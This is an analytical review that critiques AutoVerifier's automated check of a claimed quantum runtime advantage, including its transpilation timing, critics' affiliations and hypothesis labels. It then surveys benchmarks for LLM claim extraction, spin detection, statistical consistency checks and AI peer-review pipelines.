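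The score also depends on how AutoVerifier divides the paper into claims. It put the two IBM processors, Marrakesh and Kingston, into one supported claim. Splitting that claim in two would have raised the score to 7 out of 21, or 33%, without any change in the paper. The score also gives the name of a processor as much weight as the claim of an advantage.

This is a problem because AutoVerifier uses the score in the next layer to weight each source.

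### Do two seconds remove the advantage?

AutoVerifier estimated that the omitted transpilation would take about 2 seconds. BF-DCQO's reported times were mostly between 0.2 and 2.2 seconds, so Du and colleagues conclude that including transpilation would "roughly double" the quantum time and "largely eliminate the claimed speedup".

The first half is right only for the slowest of these runs. An extra 2 seconds nearly doubles a 2.2-second run but makes a 0.2-second run 11 times as long.

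The effect on the lead over simulated annealing varies just as much. If the quantum run takes t seconds and the lead is 3.5×, annealing takes 3.5t. With the omitted time added on both sides, the lead becomes

(3.5t + 1.65) / (t + 2).

The lead is 2.2× for t = 2.2 and 1.1× for t = 0.2. BF-DCQO also begins with simulated annealing, so its runtime should arguably include the 1.65 seconds of start-up as well. Adding that time reduces the lead to 1.6× for t = 2.2 and makes it a loss (0.6×) for t = 0.2.

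A real example falls in between. On one problem with 156 variables, BF-DCQO found a slightly better solution in 1.3 seconds than annealing found in 6 seconds, making it at least 4.6× faster. Adding the omitted time reduces this lead to 2.3×, or to 1.5× if the start-up time of annealing is also counted in BF-DCQO's total.

The appendix gives times for all 20 problems in the comparison with CPLEX, so readers can test the statement directly. The result depends on what the overhead includes and how often it occurs.

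| Time added to each quantum run | Median lead over CPLEX | Largest lead | Problems on which BF-DCQO is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3× | 84.7× | 20 of 20 |
| 2 seconds once | 2.2× | 7.9× | 20 of 20 |
| 2 seconds in every round | 1.0× | 7.9× | 9 of 20 |
| 6.3 seconds once | 1.0× | 2.7× | 10 of 20 |

A single 2-second delay removes most of BF-DCQO's lead but leaves it ahead on every problem. If the delay occurs in every round, BF-DCQO is about level with its competitor. Transpilation need not happen in every round, so AutoVerifier's conclusion is too strong for the overhead it describes.

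The 2 seconds may be mislabelled. The target paper gives no figure for transpilation. *The Quest for Quantum Advantage in Combinatorial Optimization* (Chandarana, Gomez Cadavid and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by Kipu, IBM and the Zuse Institute Berlin, reports about 0.5 seconds for transpilation. Sending the job, preparing the circuit on IBM's servers and returning the data take another 5.8 seconds, bringing the total to the 6.3 seconds in the last row. These times come from a different IBM processor, so that row is only a rough estimate.

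*Comparing Quantum Annealing and BF-DCQO* (Farré, Ordog and colleagues, 2025) quotes an IBM rule of thumb that estimates the total time for a quantum job as 2 seconds plus 0.00035 seconds per execution. AutoVerifier may have taken its 2-second figure from there, in which case it labelled a general overhead as transpilation.

Kipu has a reasonable argument for leaving transpilation out. All the problems in a group share the same circuit and differ only in its settings, so a user could translate the circuit once and reuse it. Chandarana and colleagues make this argument in the target paper, but AutoVerifier's published account doesn't mention it. The argument is weaker for leaving out time on IBM's servers, because a customer has to wait through that time whatever the cause.

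### What the outside papers showed

The internal checks rated the central claim "partly" supported. AutoVerifier rejected it only after the fourth layer found published criticism, so it matters what the critics tested.

Tuziemski, Pawłowski and colleagues (2025), in *Recent quantum runtime (dis)advantages*, call the claimed advantage "unfounded" because the times were estimates that left out overheads. They also argue that Kipu compared BF-DCQO with weak competitors. CPLEX can't handle products of three variables directly, so it has to rewrite the problem with extra variables and constraints, which slows it down.

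They used a simulated bifurcation machine as a stronger competitor. This program treats the variables as moving particles that settle at +1 or −1, and it can run many attempts at once on a graphics processor. In their comparison it beat BF-DCQO except in one 100-variable case, where BF-DCQO's solution was very slightly better but took twice as long. An optimised version of simulated annealing also beat BF-DCQO.

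The comparison was indirect because Kipu had not published its test problems, and Tuziemski and colleagues report that a request for them went unanswered. They generated 50 problems of each type and size from the published description and compared their results with Kipu's published numbers. They used an Nvidia H100, a far more powerful machine for this purpose than Kipu's 48-core processor. The results are good evidence that a classical computer can match BF-DCQO, but not that it can do so on equal hardware.

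AutoVerifier states that end-to-end timing by Tuziemski and colleagues eliminates the advantage, but they never reran BF-DCQO with end-to-end timing. They measured end-to-end time on a D-Wave annealer, a different kind of quantum computer, and based their criticism of Kipu's timing on Kipu's paper.

Farré and colleagues work for D-Wave, a competitor of Kipu's hardware partner IBM. They tested whether the quantum processor contributes anything by replacing the quantum step with a deliberately poor program. The program starts from a random solution and goes through the variables once, flipping each one if that improves the result. The rest of the procedure, including the biases carried from one round to the next, stays the same. They call this version BF-Null.

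On small problems in which every variable interacts with every other, BF-Null found the best solution more often than BF-DCQO. On a problem with 156 variables, the two produced very similar solutions. BF-Null took 0.032 seconds to produce 1,000 solutions, compared with an estimated 23.5 seconds or more for BF-DCQO. If a crude substitute for the quantum step does as well, that step probably adds little.

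But these problems came from two earlier papers on BF-DCQO, including *Bias-Field Digitized Counterdiabatic Quantum Algorithm for Higher-Order Binary Optimization* (2024), rather than from the target paper. The target paper's version also starts from an annealing solution, and nobody has published the same substitution for it. AutoVerifier's label of "Needs Review" is about right for the hypothesis that the quantum processor contributes.

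Its commentary is less careful. Du and colleagues write that the target paper "never asks" whether the quantum part contributes. Chandarana and colleagues did ask, and tested it by giving CPLEX the same starting solution as BF-DCQO. CPLEX still took longer on 19 of the 20 problems. This test is much weaker than BF-Null because it shows only that the starting solution doesn't explain the lead over CPLEX, not what would happen without the quantum step.

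### Kipu's later papers

AutoVerifier treats Kipu's own later work as the most compelling evidence against the claim. It describes a retreat from "runtime quantum advantage" in May 2025 to "hybrid sequential quantum computing" in October 2025, and then to an admission in March 2026 that classical solvers "reach or surpass" the hybrid.

The claim grew stronger in the second step. *Hybrid Sequential Quantum Computing* (Chandarana, Romero and colleagues, 2025) claims a speedup of up to 700× over simulated annealing, compared with 3.5× in May, and describes the improvement as "at runtime quantum-advantage level". Kipu's paper also came before the criticism by Tuziemski and colleagues, since it has the lower number on arXiv, a preprint server that numbers papers in order of submission. AutoVerifier hints at the reverse order, with Kipu softening its language after the criticism.

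The third step is real, but AutoVerifier's quotation makes it look larger than it is. In the 2026 benchmark, only two of five classical solvers matched or surpassed the hybrid's solutions in the same time. The researchers concede more clearly in the discussion that their results "do not establish a quantum advantage".

Their measurements support that statement. The benchmark used 20 new problems and estimated how long each solver needs to reach a target solution with 99% probability. The target was the best solution the hybrid had found, which was also the best possible one in 14 cases. The strongest classical solver, a version of parallel tempering, needed about 2 seconds on average. The hybrid needed 14 seconds on one group of problems and 25 on the other. It was faster on average than simulated annealing, which needed about 46 seconds on both groups.

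The benchmark comes closer than Kipu's other papers to answering the critics. It includes stronger competitors, as they had demanded, and it acknowledges that the contribution of the quantum step "remains open" because nobody replaced that step with a classical one. It also defends the hybrid as competitive when a user needs a good answer in less than a second. However, its times count only the quantum processor's execution and leave out several seconds on IBM's servers, so a user couldn't yet get an answer that quickly this way.

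Kipu has also given its critics some help. Farré and colleagues at first got no reply to their request for data, but a year later they received one of the test problems and used it in a revised version of their paper in October 2026. Their conclusion did not change. Kipu's researchers also explained how the circuit had handled connections between distant qubits.

AutoVerifier's overall verdict on the advantage therefore holds up, though the reasons it gives are less dependable. Classical programs can match or beat BF-DCQO, and Kipu no longer claims otherwise for its newer hybrid.

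### Commercial interests on both sides

The fifth layer searches for facts that don't appear in the scientific literature. AutoVerifier found that all six authors work for Kipu, that one of them co-founded it, and that the company sells BF-DCQO through IBM as the Iskay optimiser. Iskay went on sale in March 2025, two months before the paper appeared. AutoVerifier also listed four roles for IBM, which makes the quantum processor, owns CPLEX, hosts Iskay and employs a researcher who co-wrote the 2026 benchmark.

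These are good reasons to examine the claim closely, but not evidence that it's false. "Undisclosed" is also a strong word for them. The target paper has no statement of competing interests, but it names Kipu as the authors' employer on the first page and thanks the IBM researcher for checking the CPLEX test.

AutoVerifier checked the critics much less thoroughly. It rated the independence of Tuziemski and colleagues "High", with the note "no affiliation". Four of the five list the company Quantumz.io as an employer. All five also wrote *VeloxQ* (2025), which presents a classical solver for the same kind of problem and compares it with BF-DCQO, so they have an interest in the result even though they have no ties to Kipu.

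This error affects the verdict because the fourth layer gives more weight to independent sources. Both outside evaluations that contradict the advantage come from people with a competing product, so neither is neutral. AutoVerifier flagged this for D-Wave, which it rated "Medium". The critics may still be right, and Tuziemski and colleagues published their code and test problems so others can check their results.

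The reference list in *AutoVerifier* contains a smaller mistake of the same kind. It gives two of these critics the first names Krzysztof and Tomasz, but their own paper lists them as J. Pawłowski and P. Tarasiuk. These first names are probably fabricated.

### The final labels

The sixth layer turned all this into four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | AutoVerifier's label | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
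| The runtime advantage is genuine | Likely Hallucination | Right to reject it, but the label is wrong |
| The quantum processor contributes to performance | Needs Review | Fair |
| The advantage is a measurement artefact | Supported | Too strong, because it depends on which overheads count |
| The work is real but incremental progress | Supported | Plausible, though vague |

The target paper claims a runtime advantage in its title, so a model that reports the claim has not hallucinated it. Any error is the authors'. An analyst who saw the label "Likely Hallucination" might conclude that the model had made the claim up, and look for the problem in the model instead of the paper. "Contested" or "not supported by independent tests" would have been accurate.

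AutoVerifier has only three labels, and none of them distinguishes a claim that the evidence refutes from one that a model invented. This is a serious gap in a system designed to prevent uncritical repetition, because that distinction is the reason for having an intra-document check.

The confidence levels are hard to interpret. AutoVerifier reports low semantic entropy (0.12) and agreement among all three models for findings such as the use of real quantum hardware. For the claimed advantage, it reports higher entropy (0.68) and agreement from only one of the three. Du and colleagues don't name the models or explain how three of them took part in a run by a single agent. Semantic entropy also cannot detect mistakes that a model makes every time.

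### Does AutoVerifier work "reliably"?

Du and colleagues conclude that their results show that structured verification "can reliably evaluate" new technologies. AutoVerifier's own overclaim check would probably object.

The AutoVerifier paper reports one case, which is not enough to measure how reliable the method is. The researchers did not repeat the run to see whether it gave the same verdict, try a sound paper to see whether AutoVerifier would accept it, or ask a specialist to check the findings. They claim the method works in any field but tested it in only one. On AutoVerifier's own scale of evidence, that conclusion belongs at level 5, an assertion by the authors. It also resembles the errors they found in the target paper, which generalised from a result on selected problems.

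The case was also favourable because the rebuttals and the 2026 benchmark had already appeared when AutoVerifier ran, so its main task was to find and combine published criticism. That is useful to an analyst who doesn't know the field, but new papers have no rebuttals. If AutoVerifier had been run on the target paper the day it came out, the fourth layer would have had little material to use, and the verdict on the central claim might have stayed at "partly supported".

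Du and colleagues present their lack of expertise as a rigorous test of the system. It shows that people without expertise can run the system, but it also meant that nobody on the team was well placed to notice the mistakes about transpilation, the critics' employer or the October paper. Catching most of these mistakes required patience more than knowledge of physics, because the correct information was in the cited papers.

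The biggest gap is that Du and colleagues didn't test their prediction that a "naive" language model "would likely" report that the advantage had been achieved. The experiments on spin and flawed papers make this plausible for an older model given a plain request. A recent model with web access might well have found the same rebuttals if asked whether the claim was true. Without a comparison, it's unclear whether the result came from the six layers, the search for other papers, or just asking whether the claim was true.

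## How accurately the single steps work

Du and colleagues published only one run of AutoVerifier, which isn't enough to show how often each layer is right. Other researchers have tested the steps separately. Models from 2024 missed roughly a third of the main claims in a paper and were worse at picking out the evidence. Comparing a conclusion with the rest of its abstract works better, at least for simple clinical trials. Programs that recalculate statistics are the most dependable, but they can check few claims.

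### Finding the claims

*Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLAIM-BENCH, a set of 100 AI papers in which four PhD students marked the core claims and the passages that support them. The students marked 331 different claims, about three per paper. Six models then read the full papers and did the same.

Precision is the share of a model's claims that match the students' claims, and recall is the share of the students' claims that the model found. F1 combines the two with the same formula as ROUGE-1. The table shows each model's best results across three ways of prompting.

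| Model | Claims: precision | Claims: recall | Claims: F1 | Evidence: precision | Evidence: recall | Evidence: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Gemini (experimental) | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Llama 70B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
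| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

People don't fully agree on this task either. When other annotators marked 30 of the papers again, Javaji and colleagues measured an F1 between annotators of 0.76 for claims and 0.66 for evidence. These scores are more realistic targets than a perfect score of 1.

The precision figures probably understate how well the models do. James and colleagues got about twelve claims per paper from the abstract and introduction alone. A model that lists twelve real claims loses precision if the students marked only three of them. Recall matters more for a pipeline, because a later step can discard an extra claim but can't check a missing one.

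Judging one sentence at a time seems much easier. James and colleagues had eight models vote on whether each sentence contained an author claim, and a manual check of 200 sentences found the votes correct in over 98% of cases. Extraction that also requires rewording is harder. In Dycke and Gurevych's study, human checkers judged only 77% of the extracted parts accurate.

### One request or many

Javaji and colleagues also tested whether splitting the work helps. In the single-pass method, the model extracts claims, evidence and conclusions together from one prompt. In the three-pass method, it extracts the claims first, finds evidence using a second prompt that includes those claims, and then extracts conclusions using a third. In the one-by-one method, it searches for evidence separately for each claim.

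According to the paper's abstract, the split methods returned "over 4x" as many claim-evidence pairs as the single pass. This figure counts pairs whether or not they are correct. With the one-by-one method, Claude returned 639 pairs and Llama 659, but the students had marked only 346. If each of the students' pairs can match only one of Claude's, at least 293 of Claude's pairs (46%) had no match. The single-pass counts in the discussion are for GPT-4 Turbo (152) and Ministral (166), so these numbers don't show a fourfold gain for any one model.

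The split methods helped most clearly on long papers. Recall fell as papers got longer, but it fell less with these methods. The one-by-one method, however, was the slowest.

Even when the work is split across several prompts, if the first prompt misses a claim, none of the later ones will look for its evidence. The six models also predate most reasoning models, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

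### Splitting claims and keeping their conditions

A sentence in a paper often contains several claims, and a checker can give a clearer verdict if it takes them one at a time. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) propose three tests for extracted claims. The source must entail every claim, the claims must cover all the verifiable information in the source, and each claim must keep the context it needs.

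The evaluation deliberately omits a fourth test, whether each claim is as small as possible, because there is no clear point at which to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim for each state, but one could also extract the claim "California exists".

*LLM-based Atomic Propositions help weak extractors* (2026) proves that taking A out of "A and B" is safe when the two parts are logically independent. "The method trains faster and uses less memory" can therefore be split into two claims. "The method trains faster at the same accuracy" can't be split safely, because the method might have one setting that is fast and another that is accurate. Each half would then pass a check even though no setting is both.

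Metropolitansky and Larson test whether missing context matters by checking a claim twice, once as extracted and once with all its context restored. If the verdict changes, the extraction lost something important. Their example is a sentence about John Smith defending government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker might reject it after finding that Smith opposes regulation of AI.

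Claimify, a claim extractor, skips any sentence whose meaning is unclear even in context. This prevents wrong guesses, but it could leave the vaguest claims in a technical paper unchecked.

Triples lose more information than sentences do. AutoVerifier's format, for example, has no place for conditions. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which describes a checker for medical answers, puts them in the middle part of the triple, as in ("Drug A", "reduces X when", "taken with food"). This keeps the condition, but software that compares triples by their middle part may then treat "reduces X when" and "reduces X" as different effects.

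Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues (2024) show in *LLM-Resilient Bibliometrics* that claims can seem to conflict when extraction drops their conditions. They extracted triples from 188 papers on language models and quantum computing, grouped those with similar subjects, and marked a pair as inconsistent if the verbs were opposites. In one such pair, initialisation impeded an optimisation process in one triple and accelerated it in the other, though both statements could be true in different contexts.

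Of the 4,724 pairs from the same paper, 175 (3.7%) came out as inconsistent, compared with 0.5% of pairs from different papers. Lost context is a more plausible explanation for many of these same-paper conflicts than papers contradicting themselves. The software also discarded any triple with a subject or object longer than six words, because such phrases may contain nuances that a triple can't express. That rule would tend to remove the most carefully qualified claims.

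Sternfeld and colleagues used older language software, and current models should extract better triples. Earlier programs also had difficulty rewriting claims to stand alone. *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025) reports that one by Jansen and Kuhn succeeded in only 29% of cases. A simple safeguard is to store the original sentence and its location with each triple, so that the checker can judge the sentence and use the triple only for searching.

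### Connecting criticism to claims

Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) built *CLAIMCHECK* from 60 human-written reviews of 41 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS had rejected. They marked 168 passages that dispute something in the paper, and could link 120 of them to a total of 154 specific claims. Four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1) then attempted similar tasks.

The models classified criticisms well when given them. For o1, agreement with the human labels was 0.95 on whether a criticism concerned novelty and 0.71 on whether it concerned insufficient evidence. When o1 was given only the claim and the paper and had to find the weakness itself, agreement fell to 0.13 and 0.09, close to chance.

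GPT-4o, used as a judge, classified 80 to 86% of the models' criticisms as raising a different issue from the reviewer's. Such criticisms can still be valid, but Ou and colleagues found many of them too generic, and some were based on the false premise that the paper did not discuss the claim at all.

This test was lenient in one respect, because a reviewer had disputed every claim in it and the prompt asked the model to describe a weakness. It therefore can't measure how often the models would invent a weakness in a sound claim. Ou and colleagues also consider the collection too small for training, so there are no results for models fine-tuned on it.

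### Scoring overclaims

James and colleagues built RIGOURATE, a system that first searches a paper for evidence about a claim, then scores how far the claim goes beyond that evidence. They fine-tuned models for both steps on 536 papers and tested them on 77 others.

| Step and model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, MiniLM | Average precision | 44.1 | 45.5 |
| Search, E2Rank-0.6B | Average precision | 47.6 | 52.4 |
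| Search, Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Average precision | 45.9 | 54.2 |
| Scoring, LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B | Concordance | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Scoring, InternVL3.5-8B | Concordance | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Scoring, Qwen3-VL-8B | Concordance | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the search ranks relevant passages near the top of its list. The best search usually put a relevant passage in one of the first few places, but its top 20 passages contained only 48% of the relevant evidence. That may be enough to confirm a claim, but the evidence outside the top 20 could include a table that contradicts it.

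Two design choices increase this risk. The models that labelled the training data had to select passages that support a claim, so a search trained on those labels may rank contradicting passages low. The search also covers only the captions of tables and figures. In the invented paper on image classifiers, it would cover the caption of the training-time table but none of the ten rows. The scoring step can use an image of the table, but only if the search returns it.

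Concordance measures whether two sets of scores agree in value as well as in order. For scores x and y with means μ, standard deviations σ and correlation ρ, it is

2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²).

A scorer that always scores claims 0.2 too high still ranks them correctly, so its scores have a correlation of 1 with the correct scores. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, their concordance is only 0.67.

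The fine-tuned Qwen model scored higher than any model James and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, including GPT-5-mini, which scored 0.49. Part of its gain came from the figures and tables, since a version trained on text alone reached 0.53.

However, the correct answers in this test were averages of scores by eight language models, which for some scores had also read the papers' peer reviews. Two people with PhD-level training checked 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62. The concordance of 0.58 therefore mostly measures how well one model predicts other models' scores. The eight models included a larger Qwen3-VL model, which may have given the fine-tuned Qwen an advantage.

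### Comparing sections of a paper

Instead of scoring each claim, a checker can answer the same question from two parts of a paper and compare the answers. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Windisch, 2026) describes a test of this on 250 cancer trials, each with two groups of patients and one main outcome. Two people recorded whether each trial had met its main goal, and 104 had not. OpenAI's o1 made the same judgement twice, first from the abstract's conclusion alone and then from the title and full abstract.

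The o1 model recognised successful trials with an F1 of 0.932 from the conclusion alone and 0.97 from the full abstract. These scores don't measure how well it found spin. Spin is possible when o1 judges a failed trial successful from the conclusion but not from the full abstract.

That happened in ten trials.

| What the conclusion did | Trials |
|---|---|
| Left out the main outcome | 6 |
| Reported an improvement in a subgroup | 1 |
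| Mixed the main outcome with secondary ones | 1 |
| Named the better treatment without saying it was the control | 2 |

The last two are false alarms, since a reader of those conclusions would still learn which treatment worked better. Many readers would call the other eight conclusions questionable. For comparison, Windisch looked at ten failed trials that o1 had recognised from the conclusion alone. Only one of those conclusions left out the main result for the whole group of patients.

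Eight useful warnings out of ten is a good rate for such a simple method. But nobody checked all 250 trials for spin, so we don't know how many cases the method missed. The ten trials also include only those where the human labels confirmed the second verdict. An editor checking new papers wouldn't have those labels and would see some extra false alarms.

The method compares a conclusion with the paper's abstract, which can leave things out. *AI-Facilitated Analysis of Abstracts and Conclusions* reports a test against the full text, but of only one paper. The tested paper's conclusions section mentioned "90 mL" of a product and "40-fold enriched water", neither of which the main text supported. In 20 runs each, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the 90 mL 19 times. Gemini also caught the 40-fold enrichment 19 times, but o3 never did.

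In *Do Methods Support the Claims?*, Ballakuraya, Mahyari and Srinivasan (2026) use GPT-4o to compare a paper's introduction with its methods. The model lists what the authors present as new, looks for the parts of the method that would deliver it, and writes a review. Four scientists rated how well the reviews of 20 papers captured the human reviewers' concerns. The average rating was 3.29 out of 5, where 3 means that a review captured about half of the concerns. The two more experienced scientists gave an average of 3.75, and the other two 2.83.

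Each scientist also rated a decoy, a review that the system had written for a different paper. The results section gives no average rating for the decoys, so readers can't tell how much of the 3.29 comes from criticisms that would fit almost any paper, such as a request for more experiments.

The abstract wrongly attributes the paper's best-known figure, a significant result on novelty (p < 0.001), to human evaluation. According to the results section, it comes from a program that measured how similar the two reviews' texts were. Of the four topics, only novelty had a similarity significantly above 0.50, a threshold Ballakuraya and colleagues chose themselves. Comparing the abstract with the results would have caught this error, but their system reads only the introduction and methods.

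A system can also agree with reviewers and still be wrong. The four scientists compared one review with another, so a system that repeated a reviewer's mistake would have scored well. People also disagree about how well founded reviewers' criticisms are. When Ou and colleagues had several annotators rate this, the agreement between annotators was below 0.2.

### Checks that only need arithmetic

Software can calculate whether some statements in a paper are possible. The program statcheck finds statistical test results in a standard format, recalculates the p-value from the other numbers, and compares it with the one in the text. If a paper reports "z = 1.80, p = .02", statcheck gets a p-value of 0.07. One of the numbers must be wrong, and correcting it could make a significant result nonsignificant.

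Nuijten and colleagues (2016) ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from psychology journals. About half of the papers they came from contained at least one inconsistency. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) cites this result but misreports the 250,000 p-values as 250,000 papers.

Brown and Heathers' GRIM test checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible. Suppose 25 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper gives their average as 3.45. Their total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A total of 86 gives 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so no set of answers gives 3.45.

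If N people answer and N is below 100, only N of every 100 two-decimal averages are possible. A randomly wrong average therefore fails the test 75% of the time with 25 people and 20% of the time with 80. With 100 or more people, every two-decimal average is possible, so the test cannot detect a wrong one.

Correct data can fail this check. If three of the 25 people skipped the question, the other 22 answers could total 76, which gives an average of 3.45 after rounding. If each person's score is the average of four questions, the overall average moves in steps of 0.01, so 3.45 is also possible.

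These checks don't depend on how confident a paper sounds, and they give the same answer every time. But they detect impossible numbers rather than misleading ones. The invented paper's average of 57 minutes is correct, so it would pass any arithmetic check.

### A recent combination

Samsonau's program, sciwrite-lint, runs 23 checks on a researcher's own computer. Some use ordinary code or databases, for instance to find a citation with no entry in the reference list or a cited paper that a journal has retracted. Others use Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to compare the abstract with the body, numbers in the text with the tables, and claims with the papers they cite. The model also checks sums and percentages, so these checks, unlike GRIM, can be wrong even when the numbers are clear.

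The paper's headline recall of 98.5% comes from a test in which Samsonau planted 68 errors in 30 papers and the program found 67. All 68 were broken cross-references or citations with no entry in the reference list, which are among the easiest errors for software to find. The test did not measure whether the program can catch an abstract that contradicts a table, and the paper reports no accuracy for that check on real papers.

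False alarms were common. Claude Sonnet classified 379 of the program's findings: 14% as correct, 60% as false and 26% as uncertain. Most of the program's warnings were about references it couldn't find, often because it had searched by title alone. Samsonau has since improved the search but hasn't published a new overall rate.

### How errors add up

Suppose a pipeline finds 90% of a paper's claims, finds the right evidence for 90% of those, and judges 90% of the resulting pairs correctly. If the steps are independent, it handles

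0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or 73% of the claims, correctly from start to finish. For a paper with twelve claims, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.729¹², or about 2%.

The F1 scores in CLAIM-BENCH can't be used in this formula because F1 isn't a probability, but recall can give a rough estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 60% of the claims and 66% of the evidence. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance of finding both a claim and its evidence. This doesn't include the step of judging whether the evidence supports the claim.

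Steps are independent only if success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next, but a badly written paper makes every step harder. If each step is always right on half of the claims and right 80% of the time on the other half, it is still 90% accurate on average, but a three-step pipeline handles (1 + 0.8³)/2, or 76%, of the claims correctly. With three steps at 90%, the pipeline's accuracy can range from 70%, when no two steps fail on the same claim, to 90%, when they all fail on the same ones.

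Shared failures therefore do little harm in a chain of steps. They matter much more when a pipeline checks the same claim twice. Two checkers that each miss 10% of overclaims will both miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Running o3 twenty times would not have caught the 40-fold enrichment, but one run of Gemini probably would have.

A second check can also be one-sided. When sciwrite-lint marks a claim as unsupported by a cited paper, it looks for the most relevant sentences and checks the claim again. This can remove false alarms, but it can't catch claims that wrongly passed the first check, because those aren't rechecked.

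Even an accurate final step can produce many false alarms if overclaims are rare. If 10 of 100 claims are overclaims, a checker that is right 90% of the time about both overclaims and sound claims would catch 9 of the overclaims and wrongly flag 9 of the 90 sound claims. Half of its warnings would be false.

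## Head-to-head trials of whole pipelines

Multiplying the accuracies of a pipeline's steps gives only a rough estimate of how the whole pipeline will perform. Several teams have compared whole pipelines with a single request to a model. The comparison is fairest when both sides use the same model and a similar amount of computation, but few published trials meet both conditions.

### An early example

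In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) had a model split a summary into claims and estimate the probability that the source supports each one. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole summary, so ten claims at 0.95 each give 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. Both work for Elicit, which makes search software for scientific papers.

One test of the method used HaluEval, a set of documents that each come with one faithful summary and one containing a subtle hallucination. GPT-3.5 judged 71.2% of the summaries correctly when it checked each claim in a separate prompt, and 63.3% when it listed and checked the claims in a single prompt. With GPT-4, the method scored 76.2%, barely better than the 75.5% from ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

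George and Stuhlmüller then gave models the list of unsupported claims and asked them to revise their summaries, each of which covered eight abstracts. This cut GPT-4's estimated hallucinations from 0.84 to 0.46 per summary. Asking GPT-4 to find and correct its own false claims instead raised the number of detected hallucinations from 1.55 to 2.13. But the same kind of checker both suggested the corrections and counted the remaining errors, so the count would miss any error the checker can't detect, and it measured only faithfulness to the abstracts.

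### The AAAI-26 review system

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger pipeline, which wrote one review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

Software first converts each PDF into structured text, because in early tests the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. GPT-5 then works through five stages, each of which receives the results of the earlier ones.

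| Stage | What the model examines | Extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the gap in earlier work, the main contribution, and whether the evidence supports it | None |
| Presentation | Clarity and organisation | None |
| Evaluations | Baselines, datasets, metrics and statistics | Python |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Python |
| Significance | Novelty compared with published work | Web search |

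Three more steps follow. The model writes a draft review, rereads it against the paper to find unsupported criticisms, and revises it.

To test the system, Biswas and colleagues created a benchmark called SPECS, named after the five stages. A model edited the source files of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered papers with one planted error each. Another model judged whether a review identified the error. The baseline was a review from a single prompt.

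| Type of error | Planted errors | Single prompt | Matching stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The pipeline improved most on story errors. These are the errors closest to overclaims, because the story stage checks whether the evidence supports the main contribution.

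For most types of error, the final review did at least as well as the corresponding stage, because other stages caught some of the errors too. For significance, however, the stage identified 82 of the 154 errors and the final review mentioned only 69, so at least 13 were lost between the analysis and the text that authors and reviewers read. Fang and colleagues saw the same failure in ProReviewer. A summarisation pipeline could also lose warnings this way unless a last step checks that every important finding reaches the reader.

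The comparison has several weaknesses. The pipeline made at least eight model calls per paper and the baseline made one, so the extra computation may explain some of the gain. Two people checked a sample of 35 planted errors and agreed that only 22 were worth raising in a review. They accepted five of the six story errors but only three of the seven significance errors, so the story result is more convincing. SPECS doesn't measure false criticisms, which some participants complained about in a survey of authors and reviewers.

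### Stages, tools or extra computation?

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, running the same model three times on ten psychology papers used more computation but found no more of the 100 planted errors than running it once. If that holds elsewhere, the gain on SPECS probably came from giving the model different tasks rather than from repetition.

But a specialised system isn't always better than a plain request. In the same test, GPT-5.5 on its own caught 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper. The commercial tool Refine.ink caught 57 at about $50 per paper, and another, Reviewer3, caught 30. No system caught the seven hardest errors, which all involved deleting information, such as a statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

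Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* by running the same models with and without a pipeline. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, and tested two open-source systems. OpenAIReview reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions, equations and claims. The other system, 'coarse', sends sections to separate agents that work in parallel, then merges and filters their comments.

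| Model | Single prompt | OpenAIReview | 'coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% | 20.7% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31.4% | 45.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% | 12.3% |

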